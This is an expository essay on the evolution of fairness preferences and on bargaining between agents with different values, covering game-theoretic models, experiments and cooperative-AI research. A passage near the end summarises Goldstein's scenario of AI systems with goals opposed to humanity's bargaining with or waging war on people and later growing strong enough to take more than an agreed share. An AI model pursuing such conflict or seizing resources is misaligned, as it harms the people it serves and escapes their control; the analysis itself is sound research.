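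Each player bargains fifty times with the same partner over her lifetime. She starts with random expectations about what he will demand and revises them after every round based on what he did. In each round, she makes the demand that looks best for that round. Once their demands add up to exactly the total, neither has a reason to change, and they repeat that division for the rest of their lives.

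Torsell simulated many such lifetimes and averaged the material payoffs.

| Player | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

The fair-minded player earns more with either kind of partner, so her type must spread until it is the whole population, however rare it was at the start. Under the replicator dynamics, it would take a little over 200 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Chance can interfere with this in small populations, but when Torsell simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players each, the fair-minded type took over in 990 of them.

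Part of the advantage comes from faster agreement. A pair could divide 500 units over fifty rounds. Two selfish players take about six rounds to agree and waste 44 units in all. Two fair-minded players agree in fewer than three rounds and waste 32, because both think 5 is the best demand under most expectations about what the other will demand.

The fair-minded player also gives in less often. If the partner will demand either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player demands 2.5 once she thinks 7.5 is more likely. A fair-minded player keeps demanding 5 until she is about 71 per cent sure of 7.5, because giving in would leave her with less than her partner. She is also less greedy, but the difference is smaller. If the partner will demand either 2.5 or 5, a selfish player demands 7.5 when she is more than 67 per cent sure of 2.5, and a fair-minded player when she is more than 73 per cent sure.

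About 90 per cent of mixed pairs divide equally. The fair-minded player gets the larger share in 7 per cent, and the selfish player gets it in only 2 per cent. So the fair-minded type does well partly because unequal divisions, which she dislikes, usually favour her.

The result depends on how much players can gain or lose from an unequal division. When Torsell changed the possible demands to 4, 5 and 6, players lost little by giving in, and the advantage almost vanished. Every entry in the table was 222, except that two fair-minded players earned 223 each. With demands of 1, 5 and 9, the advantage was larger than in the original game.

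The result also depends on how the players learn. With this mild aversion to inequality, the game has the same three equilibria for every pair of types, so the equilibria alone don't show which type does better. A more calculating selfish player might demand 7.5 for a while to teach her partner to settle for 2.5, but Torsell's players can't do this because they look only one round ahead. Longer lives would also make quick agreement less important, because the first few rounds would be a smaller part of the total.

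The main limitation is that Torsell's two types compete only with each other. He also calculated payoffs for stronger aversions to inequality, up to subtracting the whole gap. The type with the strongest aversion earns more than all the others against every partner, including 240 with a selfish partner and the full 250 with another of its own type. But in his simulations this type always asks for half, so a player with a fixed habit of demanding 5 and no preferences about inequality would earn exactly the same. Torsell therefore gives a good reason why fairness might beat selfishness, but doesn't explain why a preference for fairness would beat a habit of it.

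### When nobody can see what you want

Torsell's players can respond to each other's behaviour for fifty rounds. If two people meet only once, a hidden preference is much less useful.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, show how one player's preference for fairness can change what another player does. In their game, two players claim parts of a sum before they know its size, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The second player hears the first player's claim before making hers, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than the sum. Two selfish players claim 0.5 and 0.25, so they get nothing three times out of four. A fair-minded player dislikes a gap between the claims. If she goes second, she won't answer a large claim with a small one, and a selfish first player who knows this lowers his claim to 0.3.

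The table shows what happens to a single fair-minded player in a selfish population, using the strongest concern for fairness that Kim and Lee consider.

| Player | Going first | Going second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| Fair-minded, type visible | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Fair-minded, type hidden | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

When the second player's type is hidden, the selfish first player claims 1/2 as usual. The second player responds by claiming 0.375, and they agree only one time in eight. In Kim and Lee's simulations with hidden types, only selfish players survived under most conditions. A mixture of selfish and fair-minded players survived if fair-minded players were already common and cared a lot about fairness.

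Kim and Lee conclude that even slight uncertainty about types reverses their result. Their calculations don't really support this, because they cover only players who know nothing about their partner except how common each type is. Kim and Lee also simulated 100 players on a circle who played with ten neighbours on each side but knew the type of only the nearest one on each side. Fair-minded players often survived and sometimes took over, so a little information may be enough to sustain fairness when people deal with neighbours and imitate them.

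*Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2005) cites a more general result by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo that only preferences matching material payoffs survive if players in a large population meet in small groups and know only the population's mix of preferences. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) likewise finds that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.

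This doesn't rule out fair outcomes. An even split is a Nash equilibrium in both the ultimatum game and the demand game, which is why Huck and Oechssler's punishers can persist. Kim and Lee's hidden fair-minded player has a harder time persisting because her preference lowers her payoff in almost every encounter, whereas a responder who would refuse low offers loses payoff only if someone makes one.

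### The secret handshake

Visible preferences also help types that can recognise each other, which creates a different difficulty. Dekel and colleagues show that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.

The explanation is known as the secret handshake argument. In the lake, two selfish fishers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16, but they would each earn 16.7 if both cut their effort to 3.33. Suppose a new type fishes at 4 with ordinary fishers and at 3.33 with its own kind. It earns as much as ordinary fishers do when it meets them and more when it meets its own kind, so it spreads. The same strategy works against spiteful fishers, who waste even more. Dekel and colleagues add that even a very small chance of recognising others can destabilise some wasteful equilibria.

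The handshake mainly threatens populations that waste resources because people often refuse offers or make incompatible demands. A population that divides everything equally is less vulnerable because it wastes nothing, and a readiness to refuse low offers does no harm if nobody makes them. But a 10–0 division wastes nothing either, so efficiency doesn't favour fairness over extreme inequality.

### One preference for several games

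A preference that helps in the ultimatum game may hurt in other games. In the dictator game, someone who dislikes being ahead gives money away. Güth and Napel studied players who sometimes play one game and sometimes the other, and whose partners can see how strongly each player dislikes inequality.

If players can have a separate attitude for each game, selection makes them averse to inequality in the ultimatum game and indifferent to it, or nearly so, in the dictator game. Güth and Napel compare this to schizophrenia and think it more realistic that players carry some of the same attitude into both games. If they do, and each extra unit of being ahead bothers them less than the last, proposers end up offering a quarter in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, however often they play each game.

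If each extra unit of inequality bothers people more than the last, how much they give depends on how often they need a partner's consent. When ultimatum games make up less than about 80 per cent of encounters, proposers offer 41 per cent and dictators give nothing, but above that share dictators start to give. At 82 per cent, Güth and Napel's formula predicts ultimatum offers of 46 per cent and dictator gifts of 20 per cent, which is fairly close to what people do in experiments. I wouldn't give this match much weight, because the predicted gift rises to 29 per cent at a share of 85 per cent, and nobody knows the true share.

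Güth and Napel also let the dislike of being behind and the dislike of being ahead evolve separately. Players then evolve a strong dislike of being behind and almost no dislike of being ahead. When a third player can receive a share but has no say, the other two split everything equally and the third gets nothing. The asymmetry between the two dislikes fits the evidence from people, who object more strongly and more widely to getting less than to getting more.

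The preference that evolves may also concern intentions more than outcomes. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006) put players in the same mixture of games but gave them both a desire to return kind or unkind treatment and a concern for equal outcomes, even when nobody intended those outcomes. Selection strengthened the desire to reciprocate until ultimatum offers were close to half. It kept the concern for equal outcomes so weak that dictators gave nothing, because that concern costs a dictator money and earns a responder nothing extra.

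If something prevents the two motives from separating completely, concern for equal outcomes can survive and affect behaviour, but only when ultimatum games make up at least 83 per cent of the games played. Real people seem to have kept more of this concern than the unrestricted model predicts. Falk and colleagues found that some responders rejected an 8–2 split even when the proposer had no choice, though they may have done so out of spite.

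### When a habit is cheaper

In all of these models, players respond to their partner's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask what happens if some players follow a fixed habit instead.

Suppose some of the fishers always put in an effort of 4, whoever their neighbour is. A spiteful fisher can't push them into fishing less, so with such a neighbour she puts in 4.5 and earns 15.75, the same as if her neighbour couldn't see her preference. A selfish fisher who thinks about each encounter does as well as the habitual one, but thinking takes mental effort. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if this effort lowers a player's payoff at all, the only stable strategy in a single game is the habit of doing what selfish players do in equilibrium.

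A preference can take less effort than habits when people face many games. Habits require a separate rule for each game, and the player has to learn each rule and recognise when it applies. A preference has a single setting, but the player also has to work out what to do. If each rule or setting takes 2 units of effort and working out what to do takes 5, habits for three games take 6 units and a preference takes 7. For four games, habits take 8 units, so the preference takes less effort. The preference must still perform well enough in each game, because a rule made for one game fits that game better.

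DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this with simulated populations of ten players and two versions of the lake game, one in which effort harms the other player and one in which it helps. When rules carried no penalty, habits or selfishness did best. When each rule reduced a player's earnings by about half a per cent, populations settled on a preference. This preference was mildly altruistic if players spent equal time in the two games. If nine games in ten were the harmful version, it was spiteful, and players ended up nearly as badly off as in any of the simulations. Habits still did best when the two games were almost identical or one was extremely rare, because a single rule then worked for nearly every game.

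In these simulations, the penalty for a rule was more than 100 times the penalty for working out what to do. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio may look unrealistic, but suggest that people incur the penalty for the ability to reason only once, but incur another for each new rule. They also assume that players know each other's preferences, so their result doesn't solve the problem of hidden types.

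Their answer to the secret handshake also relies on a penalty for complexity. Someone who behaves differently with her own kind needs a more complicated strategy than someone who always does the same thing. While her type is rare, she almost never meets it, so the extra complexity puts her at a disadvantage and brings almost no benefit. They prove this for a single game and only conjecture that it holds across several.

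The preferences in this model are altruism and spite, not inequity aversion. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that a dislike of inequality might evolve in a similar way, and that their approach may help predict what artificial agents learn, but they test neither idea. The case for a fairness preference is also less clear, because "ask for half" is a simple rule that works for any sum. That rule does not cover which offers to refuse, how much to give when nobody can refuse, or what to do when one partner has done more of the work. But a player could have a separate rule for each of these cases, so a preference about divisions would be an advantage only if such cases were common and varied enough.

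If that is right, it would help explain refusals in anonymous one-shot games. A person whose preference serves her well in most dealings would gain a little by making an exception when nobody will ever know. But a rule for making that exception has its own drawbacks, and it would not have been worth having if such encounters were rare while the preference was evolving.

### Partly Kantian preferences

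Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) found a preference that can evolve even when nobody can see it. It requires assortment of the kind Skyrms assumed, with people tending to meet their own type. Part of the player's motive is selfish. The rest is a version of Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. If s is the weight on the Kantian part, she values an action at

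(1 − s) × her actual payoff + s × her payoff if her partner did the same as her

Alger and Weibull show that selection favours individuals who give some weight to doing what would be best if others did the same. The favoured weight equals the degree of assortment, meaning how strongly similar types tend to meet each other. When meetings are random, assortment is zero and selection favours selfishness, as in the other results on hidden preferences.

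In Torsell's demand game, such a player can choose to ask for half even when she could get more. If her partner demands 2.5, asking for 7.5 is worth 7.5(1 − s) to her, because two people who both asked for 7.5 would get nothing. Asking for 5 is worth 5, so she asks for half if s is above one third. If her partner demands 7.5, she asks for half only if s is above one half.

She acts fairly here without caring about inequality. As a dictator, she would give nothing if every unit were worth the same to her, because when roles are random and everyone gives the same amount, gifts given and received cancel out. The Kantian part also gives her no reason to refuse a low offer from someone else. So assortment can produce people who make fair demands for a moral reason, but it doesn't explain the refusals that make an intrinsic fairness preference puzzling.

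### Conditions that favour a fairness preference

No single model needs all of the following conditions, but each of them makes it more likely that selection will favour a preference for fair division:

- The preference changes how other people behave. They may be able to see it, or they may learn about it by dealing with the same person repeatedly. Knowing only how common it is can be enough if people rarely have to pay for it, as with refusals that nobody provokes.
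- Partners adjust to what they see or learn. A preference gains nothing from someone who will do the same thing whatever happens.
- People usually need their partner's consent. If the same preference also governs what they do with unchecked power, the models by Güth and Napel and by Berninghaus and colleagues require consent in more than about four fifths of encounters before that preference makes dictators generous.
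- Giving in is expensive, either because unequal divisions are very unequal or because failed bargains waste a lot.
- People face many different kinds of bargain, and learning a separate rule for each costs more than working out what to do from one preference.
- No simpler or more selective type does just as well. A habit of demanding half can replace a fairness preference in a single game, and reciprocity can replace a concern for equal outcomes when people can tell what others intended.

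## Why might agents with different values accept a fair demand?

A preference for fair division can explain why an agent asks for half, but the other agent may not share that preference. Suppose two strangers can divide 10 units of a resource if they agree on the split. One wants to build a hospital with it and the other wants to print prayer books, and neither cares how much the other gets. If one asks for 5, does the other have any reason to agree?

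At least four arguments explain why agents with different values might accept a fair demand, and none requires both agents to value equality. The arguments work best when the two agents have interchangeable positions, so each argument also has to account for cases where one side is stronger, more patient or less in need of a deal.

### Equal demands have to fit

Suppose everyone in a population makes the same demand, d, out of a total of 1. Two people can both get what they demand only if 2d is at most 1. If everyone demands 0.4, each gets 0.4 and a fifth of the total goes unclaimed. If everyone demands 0.6, everyone gets nothing. Half is the largest demand that two people can both make and receive, and it leaves nothing unclaimed.

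Agents with different values can all appreciate that waste is bad, whether they want the resource for hospitals or for prayer books. An agent who had to choose one demand for everybody, herself included, would choose half, whatever she wanted the resource for. But a selfish agent chooses only her own demand, and if her partner is going to demand 0.8, she does better to demand 0.2 than 0.5.

Other rules also waste nothing. The older person could always take 8 and the younger 2, and O'Connor's visible groups settle on conventions much like this. Two people could also toss a coin for the whole sum, which Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) allows as a possible form of fair bargain. The coin gives them equal chances instead of equal shares, and it works as long as the loser keeps the agreement. So the argument favours an even split only among agents who can't tell their roles apart and have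 no trusted way to randomise.

### Giving way to someone who won't

A selfish proposer offers 5 out of 10 to a responder he knows will refuse less, but he would also offer 8 to one who insisted on 8. Self-interest gives him a reason to yield to any stubborn responder, so something else must explain why he would refuse to give more than half.

In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published 1960), stubbornness clearly doesn't favour fairness. Two people have until midnight to agree on a division, in a room with a turnstile that lets them leave but not come back. A player's last offer stands after he leaves. The first to leave after making an offer that favours himself, and that the other has seen, wins the bargain, because the other can only accept it or get nothing.

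Ellingsen (1997) studied what happens when obstinate and flexible bargainers compete in a population in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*. Obstinate players make a fixed demand whoever they meet, while flexible players recognise their partner's strategy and adapt to it. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) restate the model in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, calling the flexible players "responsive". A responsive player takes whatever an obstinate partner leaves and splits evenly with another responsive player.

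In Ellingsen's model, a population resists newcomers only if more than half of its members obstinately demand half and the rest are responsive. Everyone then gets half. Newcomers to such a population may do as well as its members, but no better.

Greedy newcomers earn less than the residents if more than half of the population is obstinate. Let r be the responsive share. A newcomer who demands d gets d from responsive players and nothing from obstinate ones, so he earns d × r on average, while the residents all earn 1/2. The greediest newcomer demands the whole sum and earns r, which is less than the residents earn as long as r is below one half. Responsive players act sensibly in their own interest, but each of them makes greed a little more profitable.

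A population cannot settle on a larger obstinate demand in the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of players demand 0.8 and the rest are responsive. Both types earn 0.32 on average, because the greedy players get nothing from each other. Someone who demands 0.9 earns 0.36, so greedier players spread and leave less for the responsive players. Obstinate players who demand half avoid this because they can also deal with each other. Stubbornness therefore leads to an even split only because half is the most that two players can both demand and still reach a deal.

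The result also depends on players knowing how much there is to divide. Ellingsen found that flexible players do appear in equilibrium when there is enough uncertainty about the amount. An earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995), adds that flexible players encourage greedy demands, so some bargains fail.

Dawid and Dermietzel found that equal division can break down even without that uncertainty. They simulated 100 players who could demand any number of tenths of the sum. Players copied successful strategies, but one time in a hundred they adopted a random one. When every strategy was obstinate, almost everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. When Dawid and Dermietzel also allowed responsive strategies, the players in one typical run divided the sum equally for more than 20,000 rounds and then stopped doing so for almost 10,000.

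Responsive players had become common partly by chance, because they earn as much as obstinate players when everyone is fair. A few players who demanded the whole sum then appeared and did extremely well, until they had driven out the responsive players and could bargain only with each other. Nowak and colleagues' tolerant responders undermine fairness in the same way.

The damage varied with how players learned. In one set of simulations, players who copied the best of five randomly chosen players made demands averaging 0.22 away from half and earned 0.30 out of a possible 0.50. When they copied the best player in the whole population, demands averaged 0.03 away from half and earnings rose to 0.46. Faster copying shortened the breakdowns but did not prevent them.

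### How many refusers are enough?

A proposer in an ultimatum game often doesn't know whether the responder will refuse a low offer. If a fraction f of responders refuse anything below half and the others accept a fifth, a selfish proposer earns the most by offering everyone half once f exceeds 0.375. The other responders benefit too, although they would have accepted much less. If the proposer could recognise the refusers, he could offer half only to them, and the others would lose this protection.

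However, the threshold is 0.375 only if the other responders insist on at least a fifth. If they will accept less, the proposer can try to keep more, and more responders must refuse unfair offers to deter him.

| Share he tries to keep | Refusers needed to make half the better offer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44% |
| Almost everything | Almost 50% |

When all the other responders are purely selfish, the refusers have to be very nearly half the population, for the same reason that most of Ellingsen's players have to be obstinate. A smaller minority is enough only if the other responders also refuse some low offers. Real responders seem to, but most of them would accept less than half. Fehr and Schmidt's mixture of responders, for example, leads a selfish proposer to offer a third, which is decent but not an even split.

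The proposer doesn't have to share or understand the responders' values, only to learn which offers they refuse. Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of learning in *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*. They gave responders different starting amounts of money to create groups with different standards. Responders who started with nothing tended to hold out for about half, while those who started with as much as the proposer often accepted far less.

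Rojek-Giffin and colleagues then modelled proposers who begin with a guess about what a group will accept and revise it after each answer. In simulations, selfish proposers learned each group's standard quite accurately. Proposers who disliked inequality kept making generous offers to the undemanding groups, so they rarely found out how little those groups would accept and came to believe that generosity was necessary. Experiments with 420 people, and a brain-imaging experiment with 49 more, supported these predictions.

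This suggests that fair offers could continue for some time after the people who refused low ones had gone, but only if proposers already disliked inequality. A selfish proposer has a reason to try a low offer now and then, and would notice when people began to accept it.

### Symmetry as a focal point

Learning takes many encounters, so two agents who meet once and have no shared history need another way to reach the same division. Schelling asked people to imagine playing the Nash demand game for $100 with a partner they could not talk to. Thirty-six of the 40 people claimed $50.

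There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest penny so that both people get something. To pick the same one, they need a clue that each expects the other to notice. An outcome that stands out in this way is a focal point.

An even split has an unusual advantage as a focal point. Any other division gives one agent more, and if nothing relevant distinguishes the agents, they have no rule for choosing which one. They can work this out with some arithmetic and the knowledge that their positions are alike, even if they share no religion, language or customs.

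Nash expressed the idea as a symmetry axiom. He described a bargain by the set of all pairs of utilities that the two players could reach together, with zero for each if they fail to agree. If (b, a) is possible whenever (a, b) is, swapping the players changes nothing, and the axiom requires that both get the same utility. If such players also divide the full amount of 10 units, and each one's utility is proportional to the amount he receives, each gets 5.

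The symmetry axiom doesn't require anyone to compare how badly the two players want the resource. In Nash's theory, the scale of each player's utilities is arbitrary, so multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the solution. The hospital builder and the printer of prayer books can therefore be in symmetric positions even if one of them is far more passionate. But if the hospital needs exactly 7 units and is useless with fewer, their positions are not symmetric, and agents may disagree about which division is fair.

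Nash described symmetry as an assumption that the players have equal bargaining skill. The economist John Harsanyi thought symmetry followed from rationality. Schelling quotes him as saying that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to make larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions.

Schelling replies with a counterexample. Suppose A and B can divide $100, and they readily agree that A gets $80 and B gets $20. B expected A to demand $80, A expected B to settle for $20, and each knew what the other expected. Neither made an identifiable mistake, since all their expectations were correct. If B had insisted on $50, he would have been wrong about A. Schelling concludes that equal and unequal divisions are both consistent with rationality, and that including symmetry in the definition of rationality would beg the question.

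I think Schelling is right about this, since 80–20 is an equilibrium of the demand game too. Harsanyi's principle also requires B to predict A's behaviour by imagining himself in A's place. This is sensible when B knows nothing else about A, but not when he has better evidence. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti, 2008) says that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's approach.

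For Schelling, symmetry is one of many possible clues, and only experience can show which one people will follow. In another of his questions, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax bill of $25 without talking. Mathematically this is the same as dividing a refund of $25, but 12 of 16 people split the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15. In a third question, the owner and the finder of $16 had to agree on a reward, and a mediator had suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people followed the suggestion.

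These results partly support the case for equality between strangers. Incomes and mediators are useful clues only if both sides regard them as relevant, and agents with little in common would share fewer such clues. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other details to the tax question, most people went back to an equal split. But his samples were small and informal, and the people in them probably shared a culture, so their answers can't show that agents without a shared culture would also think of an equal split.

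### When one side can afford to wait

An even split is much harder to defend when the two parties' positions differ. One common difference is patience. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing a division. A player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and this can go on for ever. Delay hurts both players, but may hurt one more than the other.

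Suppose a patient player loses 10 per cent of the value of her share with each round of delay, and an impatient player loses 20 per cent of his. Let x be the share she keeps when it is her turn to propose, and y the share he keeps when it is his. She has to offer him just enough to make waiting for his own turn pointless, and he has to do the same for her. So

1 − x = 0.8y and 1 − y = 0.9x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.28x = 0.2, so x is about 0.71. If she proposes first, she gets 71 per cent and he gets 29. If he proposes first, he gets 36 per cent and she gets 64. They agree immediately in both cases, because each can foresee what would happen if they waited.

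If both players lost 10 per cent per round, whoever went first would get about 53 per cent. As the players reply to each other faster, that small advantage disappears and they approach an even split. Patience remains an advantage even with very fast replies, when the patient player in the example would get about 68 per cent whoever went first.

Rubinstein also proved a more extreme result for players who each lose a fixed amount per round. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, she gets the whole sum, however small the difference between their losses. Each time she reasons two rounds further ahead, she can demand a little more, and because there is no last round, these gains add up to the whole sum.

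This reasoning is fair in form, because the players would exchange shares if they exchanged positions. But a patient, selfish player has no reason to offer half to a partner who would accept 29 per cent.

An agent that doesn't value fairness still has a reason to accept an even split if the other agent truly won't take less than half, because half now is better for it than nothing. An intrinsic fairness preference is therefore more useful to the weaker agent, which would otherwise have to settle for little. The preference helps only if the other agent believes it is real, and that agent might decide to hold out for more first.

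People seem to respond to both patience and fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome of a version of the game in which one player lost more from delay than the other. The experimenters could explain how far the players' opening proposals departed from their previous agreements only by allowing for a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

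### When one side can do without a deal

Unequal alternatives are a more serious problem than unequal patience, because they can make an even split worse for one side than no agreement. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives an example using a standard model in which two sides either divide a pot of resources peacefully or fight for all of it. War destroys 20 per cent of the pot. If A has a 30 per cent chance of winning, B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and will refuse half. A can expect 0.24. Both sides therefore prefer peace only if A gets between 0.24 and 0.44, and if A insisted on half, the result would be war.

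The idea that demands should fit together can still help in a different form. Each side could demand what it would get by fighting plus half of what peace saves. Peace saves 0.2, so A would demand 0.34 and B 0.66, which add up to 1. This rule treats the two sides alike and wastes nothing, but it splits only the gain from agreeing equally, so B, the stronger side, still gets nearly twice as much as A.

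The two sides must also agree about their alternatives. If B thought its chance of winning was 80 per cent, it would demand 0.74 under the same rule. A would still demand 0.34, and the two demands would add up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and advanced AI systems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Either side might also bluff.

A minority of refusers has less influence when a refusal does the proposer little harm. Suppose he gets v from elsewhere after a refusal. If he tries to keep 80 per cent, he now gets 0.8(1 − f) + vf on average, so half is the better offer only when

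f > 0.3 / (0.8 − v)

If v is 0.2, half of all responders must be refusers before the proposer will prefer an even split. If v is 0.4, three quarters must be, and once v reaches 0.5, no number of refusers is enough. Ellingsen's argument also depends on the assumption that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

Symmetry is a less useful focal point here too, because the two sides could apply it in several ways. They could divide the resource equally, divide the gain from agreeing equally, or take shares in proportion to strength. Schelling points out that Nash and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite derived conflicting solutions to the bargaining problem from mathematical considerations. Agents with different values therefore can't rely on mathematics alone to coordinate them.

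### Focal points between humans and AI systems

Goldstein uses focal points to ask whether humans and AI systems at war could limit the fighting, rather than how they might divide resources. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason strategically. Human enemies have sometimes respected limits such as borders, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Schelling stressed that it matters whether such a limit applies to both sides, so that one side can answer the other's violation in kind.

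AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. A rule against bombing cities would then protect only humans, and an AI system would gain little by respecting it. Even responding in kind requires both sides to recognise which of their actions correspond. Goldstein suggests creating these correspondences deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems territory or publicly matching each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

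This problem is less severe when two sides are dividing a resource that both can use and measure. Humans and AI systems might both want electricity, and half of the supply is the same quantity for both. An equal split could therefore stand out to both sides even where rules of war do not.

But the stronger side must also prefer that split to fighting, and continue to prefer it. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful over time, perhaps suddenly. A split that suited both sides at first might later give the AI systems less than they could take. Humans who foresaw this would have little reason to trust the agreement, even if it started out equal.

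## What happens when agents disagree about what is fair?

Suppose agents A and B can divide 100 units of electricity if they agree on the division, and get nothing otherwise. A can use every unit and values each one equally, while B values only the first 30. An equal split gives each agent 50 units, but B has no use for 20 of its units, which A could have used. Both agents may want a fair division and still disagree about which division is fair.

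### Why "equal" has more than one meaning

A fair division might equalise the agents' utilities instead of their units, but utilities have no common scale. If each useful unit counts as 1 point for A and 4 for B, they benefit equally when A gets 80 units and B gets 20. If each counts as 9 for B, they benefit equally at 90 and 10. B makes exactly the same choices on either scale, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one is right. People often compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but this works less well for agents with very different values.

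Nash's bargaining solution avoids the problem by choosing the division with the largest product of the two agents' gains. Changing B's scale multiplies every product by the same number, so the same division still has the largest product. Here A gets 70 and B gets 30, because 70 × 30 = 2,100 is the largest product available.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could get, which is 100 for A and 30 for B. If A gets x and B gets y, then x/100 = y/30 and x + y = 100, so A gets about 77 and B about 23. This solution doesn't depend on the scale either.

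The two solutions differ on an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same when options nobody would have chosen are removed. The table shows what happens as the number of units B can use falls.

| Units B can use | Nash (A–B) | Kalai and Smorodinsky (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 50 | 50–50 | 67–33 |
| 30 | 70–30 | 77–23 |

Lowering B's limit from 100 to 50 removes only the outcomes in which B benefits from more than 50 units. Nash's solution was not among them, so it stays at 50–50. Kalai and Smorodinsky reject the axiom because they think the solution should depend on the most B could have gained. They require instead that an agent never lose when more becomes possible for it at every level of the other agent's utility, a condition that Nash's solution sometimes violates.

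Both solutions satisfy Nash's symmetry axiom, but the axiom doesn't choose between them because A and B are not in interchangeable positions. If A sincerely believes the second solution is fair and demands 77, while B believes the first is fair and demands 30, their demands add up to 107 and both get nothing. A selfish B would accept 23 rather than get nothing, but a B that cared enough about fairness might refuse.

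### Self-serving judgements of fairness

People disagree about fairness even when they have the same information, partly because they tend to favour whichever view benefits them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. One participant negotiated for the injured motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Delay cost both sides money, and if they never settled, the driver's side paid what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each participant privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a good guess.

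Twenty-eight per cent of pairs failed to settle when participants knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles only after reading it. The facts and the costs of delay were the same in both conditions, so the difference probably came from how people read the file once they knew their side. In a later experiment by members of the same group, participants settled more often if they first had to list the weaknesses of their own case.

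These participants may have cared about fairness and still turned down reasonable offers, because each had come to see a different settlement as fair. A negotiator who knows he is asking for too much can lower his demand when talks begin to fail, but one who thinks he is asking only for what he is owed is more likely to see the other side's demand as an attempt to cheat him.

### Learning agents with different norms

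Artificial agents could disagree without any bias of this kind, because different people trained them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them. Each company chooses a welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for everyone. If the companies choose different functions, their systems may fail to cooperate, even though each is pursuing an impartial standard.

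One of the test games is about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, Stravinsky gives each of them 2, and going to separate concerts gives both nothing. Three choices can each be defended on principle. Bach has the largest total, and Stravinsky is best for whoever does worse. Tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product, so it is Nash's solution.

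Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two existing algorithms designed to encourage cooperation, then paired agents that had trained separately. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs typically cooperated. In games with several such ways, pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs trained on different functions did much worse.

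In the most complex of these games, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and others only alone. Always collecting the shared coins gave the largest total but benefited one agent more, so an agent that also cared about equality would occasionally let the disadvantaged one collect a coin alone. An agent trained with the tit-for-tat algorithm sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it, although the other agent was following an impartial standard too.

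Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When an agent's partner departed from the expected behaviour, the agent first checked whether the partner was following another function in the set. If so, the agent chose again at random from the set. It punished only behaviour that none of the functions explained. This greatly improved cooperation, even when only one of the two agents was flexible in this way.

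But flexibility also makes an agent exploitable. If the second player in the concert game will accept either concert, a partner who insists on Bach always gets 4 and leaves her with 1. She could protect herself by insisting on Stravinsky, but if both players insist, they both get nothing. An agent that accepts more standards can cooperate with more partners, but it can also lose more to a partner who accepts only one. Ellingsen's flexible players had the same difficulty with obstinate ones.

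The experiments show that training agents to cooperate isn't enough when cooperation can take several forms. But they used simple agents, a short list of welfare functions written by the researchers, and players who knew each other's rewards, so they don't show how often more capable systems would fail in this way.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way for an agent to compromise without rewarding partners who demand too much. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he describes two agents who play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. In each round, if both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents therefore get 12 each if they cooperate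 in every round. Without a deal, they defect in every round and get 8 each.

Suppose the second agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which gives (9, 14). The first agent would get 9 by accepting and 8 by refusing. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because anyone who could see from her code that she accepts such deals would never offer her anything better.

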